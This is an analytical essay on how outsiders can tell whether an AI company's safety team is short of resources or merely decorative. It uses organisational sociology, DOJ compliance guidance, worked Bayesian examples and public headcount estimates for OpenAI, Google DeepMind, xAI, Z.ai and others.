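# How to tell an understaffed AI safety team from a decorative one

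## What AI safety teams do and the two ways they fall short

An AI safety team is a group of employees at an AI company whose main job is to study, test for or reduce harm from the company's own models. Companies that build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, use many names for this work, including alignment, preparedness, safeguards, red teaming and responsible AI. Teams with the same name can do quite different work, so it is safer to identify a safety team by what it does than by what it is called.

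When an AI safety team achieves little, people usually give one of two explanations. The team may have too few staff, too little time or too little compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). Or the company may keep the team mainly because having one looks good, and make its decisions without it. These can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in either case the company may release a model with a flaw the team should have caught, and safety staff may resign and complain. The difference matters because more money helps a team that lacks people. If the company ignores the team, more money does little and may make matters worse by giving the company a bigger team to cite as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

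### What the teams do

Much of the work happens before a release. Testers check whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone acquire a biological weapon. They also attack the model's safeguards to see what gets through, which the industry calls red teaming. This testing takes time because a single test may need thousands of runs and the model often keeps changing until shortly before launch.

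Alignment research is slower. It aims to make models do what their developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. Researchers train experimental models, look for signs of deception, and study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The result may be a better training method or a warning that the current one has a problem. These experiments can use a lot of compute, which the researchers have to get from the same pool as the people building the next product.

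Other staff build safeguards and watch how people use the model after release. They write filters that block dangerous requests, limit who can use certain features, close abusers' accounts, and increasingly monitor AI agents working inside the company.

Finally, safety teams advise the people who decide on a release. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this decision as one of the most important points for reducing risk, since the company can still stop if it finds a problem it cannot fix. The team might recommend release, a delay, or release to a limited group of users. Its power to insist on its recommendation varies by company.

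Some of these jobs are new, but others have long had counterparts in other industries. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists alignment techniques, tests for dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks among the things AI companies have had to develop for themselves, but argues that they should borrow much of the rest. One candidate is the Three Lines Model, popular in finance. The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first expert support, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board of directors on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

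AI safety teams tend to do the work of both of the first two lines. An engineer who builds a filter is helping to make the product, and will probably finish the filter given enough time and colleagues. A tester who says a model is not ready is challenging the people who want to ship it, and extra colleagues won't help much if those people can ignore the challenge.

Outsiders mostly learn about this work from two kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. It typically sets thresholds in advance. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company promises to have stronger protections in place before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. Also in 2024, 16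 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, recording the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. Unlike the framework, which is a promise about future actions, it covers what the company has already done. The company writes both documents and chooses what goes into them. Even a long and candid system card can describe dozens of tests without making clear whether any of the results affected the release.

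### Two questions and four combinations

It helps to assess a safety team's resources and influence separately. The first question is whether the team has enough people, time, money and compute for its task. The second is whether its findings change the company's decisions, including how to train a model, which safeguards to add, and who gets access and when.

An understaffed team's findings can change company decisions, but the team lacks the resources for its task. A decorative team's findings rarely change decisions, and its main effect is on the company's reputation, regardless of its size or anyone's intentions. A team can have both influence over decisions and enough resources, only one of the two, or neither.

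| | Findings change decisions | Findings rarely change decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough resources** | Working as described | Decorative, though well funded |
| **Too few resources** | Understaffed | Decorative, and short of resources as well |

A team in the top left corner can still fail. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will behave as intended, so a company might fund its safety researchers generously, follow their advice, and release a model that does harm anyway. Such a failure would reflect a limit of the science, so readers could infer little from it about the company's organisation.

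An understaffed team influences the company's decisions but doesn't have enough people, time or other resources. Its testers may get five days with a model when they need three weeks, so they will miss things. But when they find something serious, the company holds the release or changes the safeguards.

A well-funded safety team can employ well-known researchers and publish excellent papers, some of which help other companies make their models safer, and still have little effect on how its own company trains and releases models. Counting staff or papers will not reveal this.

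A team that lacks both resources and influence is also decorative, although it can look merely understaffed. Its members may well complain about compute, because a refused request for compute is easy to point to. One test is to imagine the team at twice its size. Understaffing is the main problem if the company would then catch more problems and act on them. If the company would get twice as many warnings but still release on the same day, the main problem is the team's lack of influence, although the shortage is real.

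The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. Influence comes in degrees, and a company may accept every request for an extra filter while refusing every request for a delay. A team may also change few decisions because it finds few problems, so a fairer measure is the share of findings calling for a change that led to one. A team with almost no resources may produce no findings, in which case an observer cannot tell whether the company would have acted on them.

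Schuett and colleagues studied AI ethics boards, which are committees meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company. They write that how much a board reduces risk depends partly on whether its decisions are binding and whether it has the resources it needs. A weak board could also do harm, because other teams that rely on its reviews might assess risks less thoroughly themselves. The same could happen with a safety team.

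### Why "decorative" is about effect and not motive

A safety team can be decorative without anyone intending to mislead. The phrase "ethics washing", which critics of AI companies often use, does suggest such an intent. Schuett and colleagues use it for ethics principles that serve mainly as a public relations tool. But an executive can sincerely found a safety team, hire people who care deeply about the work, and still make the team decorative by approving every launch on commercial grounds because a competitor is about to ship. Conversely, a company can set up a team for appearances, and the team can gradually gain allies and then a say in decisions.

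The choice is also practical, because outsiders can sometimes find out whether a warning led to a delay, but rarely what a chief executive was thinking.

One company can have both an understaffed safety team and a decorative one, because "decorative" describes a team and its effects. Its pre-release testers might be able to delay a launch but have too little time for their work, while a large alignment group publishes research that the product teams never use. A single verdict on the company's safety work would be wrong about one of these teams.

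A team can also change from one kind to the other while the organisation chart stays the same. Schuett and colleagues mention that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. When a company accepts more risk, a finding that would once have stopped a release may no longer do so, even if the same people report it to the same managers. Their paper also describes the ethics board of Axon, a maker of tasers and police equipment. The board had operated for three years when Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it first. Nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon's board was an outside committee, not a team of employees, but the case shows that a company may fail to consult a board it has had for years.

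### Formal structure as ceremony

The idea that an organisation may have a department that barely affects its real work is much older than AI safety. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have formal structures at all. Theorists assumed that these structures spread because they coordinate work efficiently, but researchers kept finding organisations in which people broke the rules and never carried out decisions.

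Their answer was legitimacy. Once society believes that a responsible organisation has a certain kind of department, any organisation without one looks negligent and risks losing the trust of investors, employees, courts and the state. Their examples include safety departments, "No Smoking" signs and economic analyses. They say the signs protect an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them, and the analyses help to win over investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

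Structures adopted for this reason often get in the way of daily work, so organisations separate their formal structures from what they do in practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their account, managers hand activities to professionals and do not look closely at the results. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a ritual, and measures of activity replace measures of success: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials at face value because checking would be awkward for everyone.

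A team can be decorative without anyone acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things function. Their paper is the main source for defining a decorative team by its effect.

In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the number of tests a safety team ran is a "treat" figure, while the number of its warnings that led to a change is closer to a "cure" figure. If a company publishes many "treat" figures but never collects "cure" figures, that suggests its safety team may be decorative. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ considerably in practice. If that holds for AI, similar safety frameworks at two companies are weak evidence that the companies behave similarly.

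The comparison has limits. The 1977 paper offers theoretical propositions for others to test and does not measure how many departments are ceremonial. The theory also fits some organisations better than others. Decoupling should be most common where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, and least common where customers can easily judge what they get. An AI company's customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they can hardly judge whether it would behave well in a rare and dangerous situation. Decoupling is therefore more plausible for the safety work than for the product work, though this extends the theory and is not a finding. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are worse for society overall.

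### Symbolic compliance with law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied something similar in how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act made discrimination at work illegal but did not clearly define it. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's work, a 1992 article identified three features of a law that let organisations decide for themselves what compliance means: the law is ambiguous, it governs procedures, and its enforcement is weak. Employers responded by creating new offices and positions. When one of these arrangements survived a legal challenge, other employers copied it.

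A 1999 article by Edelman and two co-authors describes how employers came to believe that having an internal grievance procedure would shield them from liability, regardless of how well it reduced discrimination. Some courts then began to treat having a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, although others did not. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) develops this into a broader theory of how managers' ideas of compliance spread between organisations and shape legal doctrine.

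On this account, we should expect decorative safety teams where standards are vague and nobody enforces them. An observer who credits a company for having a safety team, a framework and a system card, without asking what they changed, makes the same mistake as a court that accepts a grievance procedure at face value.

The employers Edelman studied were interpreting a law that someone else had written, while AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks themselves, which left them even more room. Victims of discrimination can also sue, which tests whether an employer's procedures are worth anything, but many of the harms that AI safety teams work on have not happened yet, so there are no victims to bring a case. Symbolic structures can still have effects. When Edelman obtained a grant in the 1990s to study employers' internal structures further, earlier research offered few clues about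 whether they encouraged employees to assert their rights.

### The prosecutor's version

US federal prosecutors face the same problem when they assess a company's compliance programme, which is the staff, rules and training meant to prevent employees from breaking the law. If employees do break the law, the programme's quality is one factor in whether prosecutors charge the company as well. The US Department of Justice's Justice Manual tells prosecutors to determine whether the programme is merely a "paper program" by asking whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

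The manual explains "good faith" in a helpful way. It immediately restates the question as whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". Prosecutors need not read anyone's mind, because they can look at budgets and authority instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) then supplies sample questions, many of which carry over to AI with little change:

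- Has the company ever refused the compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds?
- Is there an imbalance between the technology it uses to pursue business and the technology it uses to detect risks?
- How did it respond when compliance staff raised specific concerns?
- Did it stop or modify any deals as a result?

The first two concern resources and the last two concern influence. Telling an understaffed team from a decorative one requires assessing the two separately. The department puts both under one heading, which makes sense for a prosecutor, since a shortfall in either counts against the company.

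The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors that misconduct does not, by itself, prove that a compliance programme was ineffective, and that one that caught the misconduct was probably working. Similarly, a harmful release does not prove that a safety team is decorative, and a problem the team found and reported counts in its favour. Under its 2026 enforcement policy, the department still expects companies to have effective, risk-based compliance programmes, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

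The comparison's biggest weakness is access. Prosecutors can subpoena records and testimony, while a journalist or researcher must rely on what the company publishes and what former employees are willing to say. Prosecutors also start from a known offence and a law that defines it. A safety team may be trying to prevent something that has never occurred, with methods that are still experimental, so it is often unclear whether its work succeeds in practice. It is usually easier to establish whether the company acted on what the team found.

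## Write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the evidence

A reader who already favours one explanation can make most news about a safety team fit it. If several researchers resign, someone who thinks the team was overworked will assume they were exhausted, while someone who thinks it was decorative will assume they gave up. Both become more confident in their explanation without any reason to.

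Intelligence analysts have the same problem. According to the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the information supports it, and stop looking if it does. But much of the same information usually supports other answers too. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. Heuer uses the word "diagnosticity" for how well evidence distinguishes between possible answers.

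The remedy is a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, the analyst asks how well it fits each explanation, then sets aside the items that fit all of them equally well. Analysts who try this often find that their judgment depends on very few items.

It is best to fill in the table before the news arrives, because almost any event looks predictable afterwards. A dated note with a few signs and rough probabilities is enough.

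### What to expect in each case

The table below covers the signs that outsiders most often hear about.

| Sign | If the team is understaffed | If the team is decorative | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small headcount | Expected | Common, but the team may also be large | No |
| Missed deadlines | Expected, because too few people do the work | Common, because nobody is waiting for the results | No |
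| Thin reports | Expected, with some tests missing | Common, but long reports are possible too | No |
| Departures | Common, often from exhaustion | Common, often from frustration | No |
| Refused requests for resources | Some, mainly when the whole company is short | Common, even when the cost is small | Only if the company's reasons come out |
| Dissolved teams | Possible, but another team takes over the work and the powers | Possible, and the work lapses | Only if it is clear where the work went |
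| Overruled objections | Occasional | Routine whenever the advice is expensive | Yes, if there is a pattern |
| Costly delays | Occasional, after a serious finding | Very rare | Yes, strongly |

The first four signs don't show by themselves which explanation is right, although a great deal of reporting is about them. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July 2026 that some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release. That is worrying, but it could happen under either explanation. A company may listen to its testers and still be in too much of a hurry, while one that ignores them has no reason to wait. It would be more useful to know what happened when the testers ran out of time. If the company held the release until they finished, their results probably mattered to it.

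A long report is not much better evidence than a short one. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of people who do ethics work at technology companies, suggests that the field is a good candidate for "means-ends decoupling", in which an organisation carries out a policy that does little for its stated purpose. A decorative team of this kind could run and write up every test it promised.

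A company that only wants a reputation for safety has little reason to accept a costly delay, so such delays are more informative than cheap concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, contrasts ethics as a reputational asset with ethics as a binding constraint, and a binding constraint will sometimes cost money. Both explanations predict cheap concessions, such as one more filter, so an observer should give these little weight however many there are.

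### Turning the table into odds

"Yes, strongly" is vague, and two people can agree on the words while meaning quite different things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the judgment explicit. In its odds form, with U for "understaffed", D for "decorative" and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(U given E) / P(D given E) = P(U) / P(D) × P(E given U) / P(E given D)

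The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to apply the rule to questions about single cases, such as why Chile passed a particular tax reform. To estimate each probability, they recommend assuming the explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would then be. They also suggest starting from equal odds without a good reason to favour either explanation.

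Suppose an observer thinks a company's safety team is equally likely to be understaffed or decorative, so the odds are 1 to 1. A wave of researchers then leaves, which the observer judges had a 40% chance of happening under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1, so the odds stay even.

Suppose an observer considers the two explanations equally likely. The observer writes down a probability of 0.30 that, within two years, the company will cancel a release after the team objects if the team is understaffed, and 0.05 if it is decorative. If the company then cancels one, the odds rise from even to 6 to 1 (0.30 / 0.05) in favour of "understaffed", a probability of about 86%.

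If 30 of 100 companies with understaffed teams cancel a release, and 5 of 100 companies with decorative teams do, then 30 of the 35 cancellations, or 86%, come from companies with understaffed teams.

The result depends heavily on the 0.05, which is also the number that an outsider knows least about. Companies cancel products because they work badly, cost too much to run or attract lawsuits, and a company that cancels for one of these reasons may be happy to credit its safety team. The more often that happens, the less a cancellation means:

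| Probability of a cancellation if decorative | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the team is understaffed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 50% |

Much therefore depends on exactly what the evidence is. Fairfield and Charman advise writing it as "source S stated X" instead of X. A company with a decorative team might well say it cancelled a model for safety reasons, but it would be much less likely to cancel a finished model that customers had already ordered, a week after an internal warning that someone later made public.

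The absence of a cancellation is much weaker evidence. If an understaffed team has a 30% chance of causing one, it has a 70% chance of not causing one, compared with 95% for a decorative team. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, which would lower an observer's estimate that the team is understaffed from 50% to 42%. Two years without a cancellation should therefore make the observer only slightly more suspicious that the team is decorative.

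The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 4 against "understaffed" would end at 6 to 4, or 60%, after the cancellation. One solution is to publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own starting odds. A ratio of 6 is modest by the standards of Fairfield and Charman, who suggest reserving "decisive" for evidence with a ratio of about 1,000.

All these numbers are guesses, even though they have two decimal places. Fairfield and Charman say that assigning probabilities to this kind of evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, but they think it helps people find out where they disagree. If two observers both accept the 0.30 but one thinks the 0.05 should be 0.20, they can stop arguing about the company's sincerity and look up how often AI companies cancel models for commercial reasons.

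### Forgetting that the team may be adequate

The figure of 86% depends on the assumption that the team is either understaffed or decorative. But the team might have enough resources and influence, and achieve little because of the limits of the science.

Leaving out the possibility that the team is adequate can badly distort the result. Suppose each of the three possibilities starts at one third, and an adequate team is as likely as an understaffed one to cause a cancellation. After the cancellation, "adequate" and "understaffed" are each at 46% and "decorative" is at 8%. The cancellation is good evidence against "decorative", but it doesn't help distinguish "understaffed" from "adequate".

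To tell an understaffed team from an adequate one, an observer has to go back to signs like headcount and testing time, which were useless for telling an understaffed team from a decorative one. They help here because an adequate team should not be short of staff or testing time.

"Not understaffed" is too vague an explanation to predict anything. Fairfield and Charman illustrate the general problem with a murder case in which investigators find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. Nobody can say how probable the glove is if A is innocent without first saying who else might have done it.

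### Counting one event several times

Suppose three news outlets report the cancelled release. An observer who multiplies the odds by six for each report gets 216 to 1, a probability above 99%, from a single event. The second and third reports should add only a little, by making it less likely that the first was mistaken. If all three outlets relied on the same former employee, the second and third reports add almost nothing.

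People are bad at making this correction. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked 240 American adults to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale of confidence that the economy would improve, the first group scored 15 points higher than the third. The second group scored 13 points higher, even though it had heard from no more experts than the third.

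Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the names. The result was much the same when the researchers replaced the articles with student essays, whose writers had no expertise. That makes it less likely that participants were assuming four journalists would each have checked the expert's credentials.

The same error can occur with safety teams, even without journalists. If five people resign over one decision, sign an open letter about it and give interviews, an observer who counts the resignations, the letter and the interviews separately has counted one dispute three times. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how surprising each new item is given everything already counted. Once the dispute has been counted, a letter about it is hardly surprising under either explanation.

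### Seeing only what leaks

Imagine that a team raises ten objections in a year. The company accepts eight, and outsiders never hear about them because nobody is angry. It overrules the other two, and the people who raised them talk to a reporter. An outsider who reads the story knows of only two objections, both overruled, and concludes that the company never listens.

Some of a team's influence is almost invisible even inside the company. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in industry, notes that individual employees can narrow the gap between a company's stated values and its conduct by building coalitions and persuading colleagues. If a tester persuades an engineer to change a design in its first month, there may never be a formal finding or a news story. Company publicity tends to overstate the team's influence, because it usually features problems the team caught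 and the company fixed.

Each prediction should therefore be the probability that outsiders would hear about an event, which can be much lower than the probability that it happened. For a secretive company, the probability that outsiders would hear may be close to zero whether the safety team is understaffed or decorative.

Researchers can run into the same problem when they choose which companies to study. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that ethical oversight can lose influence under competition while the formal structures stay in place. Frimpong reports this pattern at all four companies, but they were chosen partly because each had a documented controversy, internal dissent or ethical dispute, so we can learn little from this result about how common the pattern is. The study relies on public sources and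 does not claim to generalise statistically.

The Microsoft case also shows why it helps to commit to predictions first. Frimpong found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI, but took the case as a sign that even mature structures are at risk. That may be right, but if both conflict and its absence support a theory, neither tests it well.

### Treating silence as good news

A company with no leaks, resignation letters or reported disputes can look better than one with many. Most public evidence about safety teams concerns OpenAI, so mistaking a lack of evidence for a good sign tends to favor its competitors.

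Silence can even be a bad sign. In theory, a company with good news has every reason to publish it, so people should assume that a company which publishes nothing has something to hide. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

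Companies have reasons to stay silent that players in a laboratory game don't, such as protecting trade secrets, following legal advice, or a policy of never commenting on internal matters. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends asking why the expected evidence is missing: because the event didn't happen, outsiders couldn't normally observe it, someone is hiding it, or nobody looked. If a company usually publishes its test results but leaves them out for one model, the omission is suspicious. If it has never published any, outsiders can safely conclude only that they don't know, and the odds should stay roughly where they started.

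### When the shortage is the method

A serious objection to separating the two explanations at all is that an executive who wants a safety team to have no influence can give it too few people and too little compute to finish the tests that might cause trouble. This is easier than overruling the team. The team then looks understaffed, and the company can truthfully say that it has never ignored a warning.

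The objection is partly right, because a team can start out understaffed and become decorative. Frimpong lists shortened review time among the ways oversight loses its influence. Being short of staff also makes it harder to persuade colleagues. The ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* lacked organisational support and had to negotiate with their coworkers to get anything changed, which is slow work for a small group.

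But you can still tell the two apart over time by checking whether the company supplies the resources once it knows about the shortage and can afford to fix it. A company that wants the findings will normally pay for them. If it knows the team cannot finish its tests and could easily fix this but doesn't, it is choosing to go without the results.

Applying the test takes some care:

- **Knowledge.** Someone with control of the budget has to have heard about the shortage. A complaint that never got past a middle manager shows that the reporting line is poor, but not that the leadership refused.
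- **Cost.** "Affordable" means affordable for this company. If product teams were also waiting for chips that month, a refusal means little. If they received large new allocations the same week, it means a lot.
- **Time.** Hiring a good researcher can take many months, while a company can reassign existing chips within days. A slow response is easier to excuse for staff than for compute.
- **Delivery.** An announcement is not enough. The people or the compute have to reach the team.

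The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider whether a company that has broken the law honestly analysed the causes and revised its compliance programme in light of what it learned. The department also expects more formal operations and greater resources from large organisations than from small ones. By that standard, a safety team at a start-up could stay understaffed for years for ordinary reasons, but a small shortage at a company that spends billions of dollars on compute ought to be temporary.

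The answer can update the odds like any other evidence. Suppose the odds for the invented company are 6 to 1 in favour of "understaffed" when it learns that its testers need a little more compute. Six months later it has given them none, although its product teams got plenty. If an observer gives that outcome a probability of 0.20 under "understaffed" and 0.60 under "decorative", the ratio of one third reduces the odds to 2 to 1. The cancelled release is still evidence for "understaffed", but the case is now much less clear.

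The test is more useful when a company fails it than when it passes. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes a "hoop test" as one that an explanation must pass to remain viable. Whether the company supplies resources it can afford is roughly a hoop test for the "understaffed" explanation. Passing it does not show that the team has influence, since a decorative team can be well funded.

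## Measure staff and testing time against the workload

To judge whether a safety team is understaffed, an observer needs to know its size and its workload. Companies rarely publish either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, not including Microsoft. For the index, the nonprofit asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff it had on teams focused mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their size, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. The other four, including xAI, did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

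Outsiders therefore have to estimate.

### Ways to count from outside

Some teams list their members on a web page. These lists are a good place to start because they give names, but companies have little reason to keep them current, and a list may omit junior staff or anyone who prefers to stay anonymous.

Research papers also supply names, but some of those people won't be on the safety team, because interns, academics and engineers from other teams often help with a single project. The list will also miss people who never publish, including many who build filters or test models just before release. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the size of company teams partly from their research agendas and publications. The post acknowledges that this could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

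Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover more people, but many staff at AI companies have titles like "member of technical staff", which don't specify what they work on. People also update their profiles late. One head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, announced his job change on LinkedIn weeks after it happened, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

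Job adverts show where a company wants to grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has used them to infer companies' plans, for instance from seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind. Adverts are more useful for spotting a shortage than for counting staff, because one advert may lead to several hires or none. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes the group's daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which anyone can use to check how long a safety vacancy has stayed open. A job that stays open for six months suggests that the company knows it needs someone, although good candidates may simply be scarce.

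The company's own statements about staffing should be the most accurate, since it has the payroll, but it also decides who counts as safety staff. Former employees often have a more accurate picture of who did the work than the organisation chart gives. But their knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave, and those who talk to reporters are often unhappy with the company.

Two incomplete lists can give a better estimate of a team's size than either one alone. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose an observer finds 40 safety staff at a company through papers and 50 through profiles, with 20 names on both lists. The profiles include half of the people who wrote papers, so they probably include about half of the whole team, which puts its size at about 100 (40 × 50 / 20).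 If people who publish are more likely than their colleagues to have an informative profile, as they probably are, the true figure is above 100.

### Who counts as safety staff

The definition of safety staff can affect a headcount far more than the counting method does. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure for OpenAI as roughly 200. OpenAI may well have hired safety staff between the two counts, but thirteenfold growth in about a year is hard to believe. The count of 15 covers people who work full-time on technical safety research, while the estimate of 200 has no published definition. Mentat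 notes that alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

A count of AI safety staff can be inflated by including everyone in content moderation, security and product policy, since only some of their work concerns AI safety. A moderator who closes the accounts of people using a chatbot for fraud reduces harm from an AI model, but one who removes spam from a social network does not. This distinction matters a lot at Meta and Google, which moderate enormous platforms. Security engineers may protect office laptops or build the isolated environments in which testers run dangerous models. Product policy staff may write rules on what a model should refuse or handle advertising standards.

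Safety staff can also drop out of a headcount without leaving the company. If a company moves the people who build its filters into product teams, its "safety team" will look smaller even if nobody's work has changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI says it has not disbanded the team. If the report is right, a count of Preparedness staff would be zero no matter how many people still do the work.

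In February 2026, Elon Musk responded to reports that xAI had dismantled its safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). That answer doesn't identify which staff work on safety, so a count could include the entire company or nobody.

It helps to count safety staff in two ways and publish both counts. The narrow count includes researchers and testers who work full-time on the safety of the company's own models. The broad count adds everyone else whose main job is to reduce harm from those models, including people in product teams. Neither count should include staff who moderate ordinary social media or handle the company's general security. If the broad count rises while the narrow one falls, the company may have moved people from research into products.

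### The figures for each company

The table gives the most useful public estimates, several of which are rough.

| Company | Number | Date | Who the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, with no published definition | Mentat, on Olson's column |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2025 | Full-time technical safety staff | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
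| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2025 | Full-time technical safety staff | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | Safety team, with no published definition | Mentat, on Olson's column |
| Z.ai | "10+" | July 2026 | Technical staff of its Safety Center | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | Named teams only | July 2026 | Alignment science, interpretability, red teaming, safeguards and others | Future of Life Institute |
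| Meta | Named teams only | July 2026 | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and AI security | Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | No figure | | | |

Olson's total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI was about 373 people, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Subtracting the figures for OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. This is the closest figure to a recent count for Anthropic, but it is a poor substitute because it includes Google DeepMind.

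A company's reported safety headcount can fall because the company changed which teams it counts. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical staff. Seven months later it reported "10+". The first figure covered three teams, including one that handled post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Much of that work has little to do with safety. The second figure covered only the Safety Center, so Z.ai may not have lost anyone.

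The claims about xAI are more dramatic and need more care. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, announced in early February 2026 that he was leaving. Former employees then spoke to The Verge, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. AIChief's *Unpacking xAI's Mass Exodus* adds that Musk had just announced four main divisions. They covered the Grok chatbot, coding, images and video, and a project to emulate whole companies, but not safety.

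These articles seem to rely on the same Verge report, so they should count as one piece of evidence. A missing division also proves little, since safety staff could work inside the Grok division. But the figure of two or three people, published a month later, is a weak rebuttal. In July the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, though this may be partly because the company didn't answer the survey. The best estimate is zero to three dedicated staff in early 2026, a difference that hardly matters for a company training models of that size.

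### From 30 to 16 at OpenAI

The best-known count of safety staff is from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

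Kokotajlo had left in April, was openly critical of the company, and gave only approximate numbers. But the article names eight of the roughly 14 people who had left, including cofounder John Schulman, so readers can check more than half of the departures. That makes it a better source than most accounts by former employees. His estimate covers only people working on the dangers of future systems. Goldman notes that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, and that some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

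The company has changed a great deal since. By mid-2026 it had given the Future of Life Institute a list of eight safety subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and the automation of alignment research. In July it put its safety and research teams under one executive, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes.

The figures for OpenAI's safety staff (a fall from 30 to 16 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and later 200) can't be read as a single trend, because three different people produced them using at least two definitions. There seems to be no later count using Kokotajlo's definition, so we don't know whether the group he described recovered, shrank further or became impossible to separate from the rest. The fall from 30 to 16 is good evidence that one kind of safety work lost people in 2024, but weak evidence of staffing levels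 in late 2026.

### Staff-days per release

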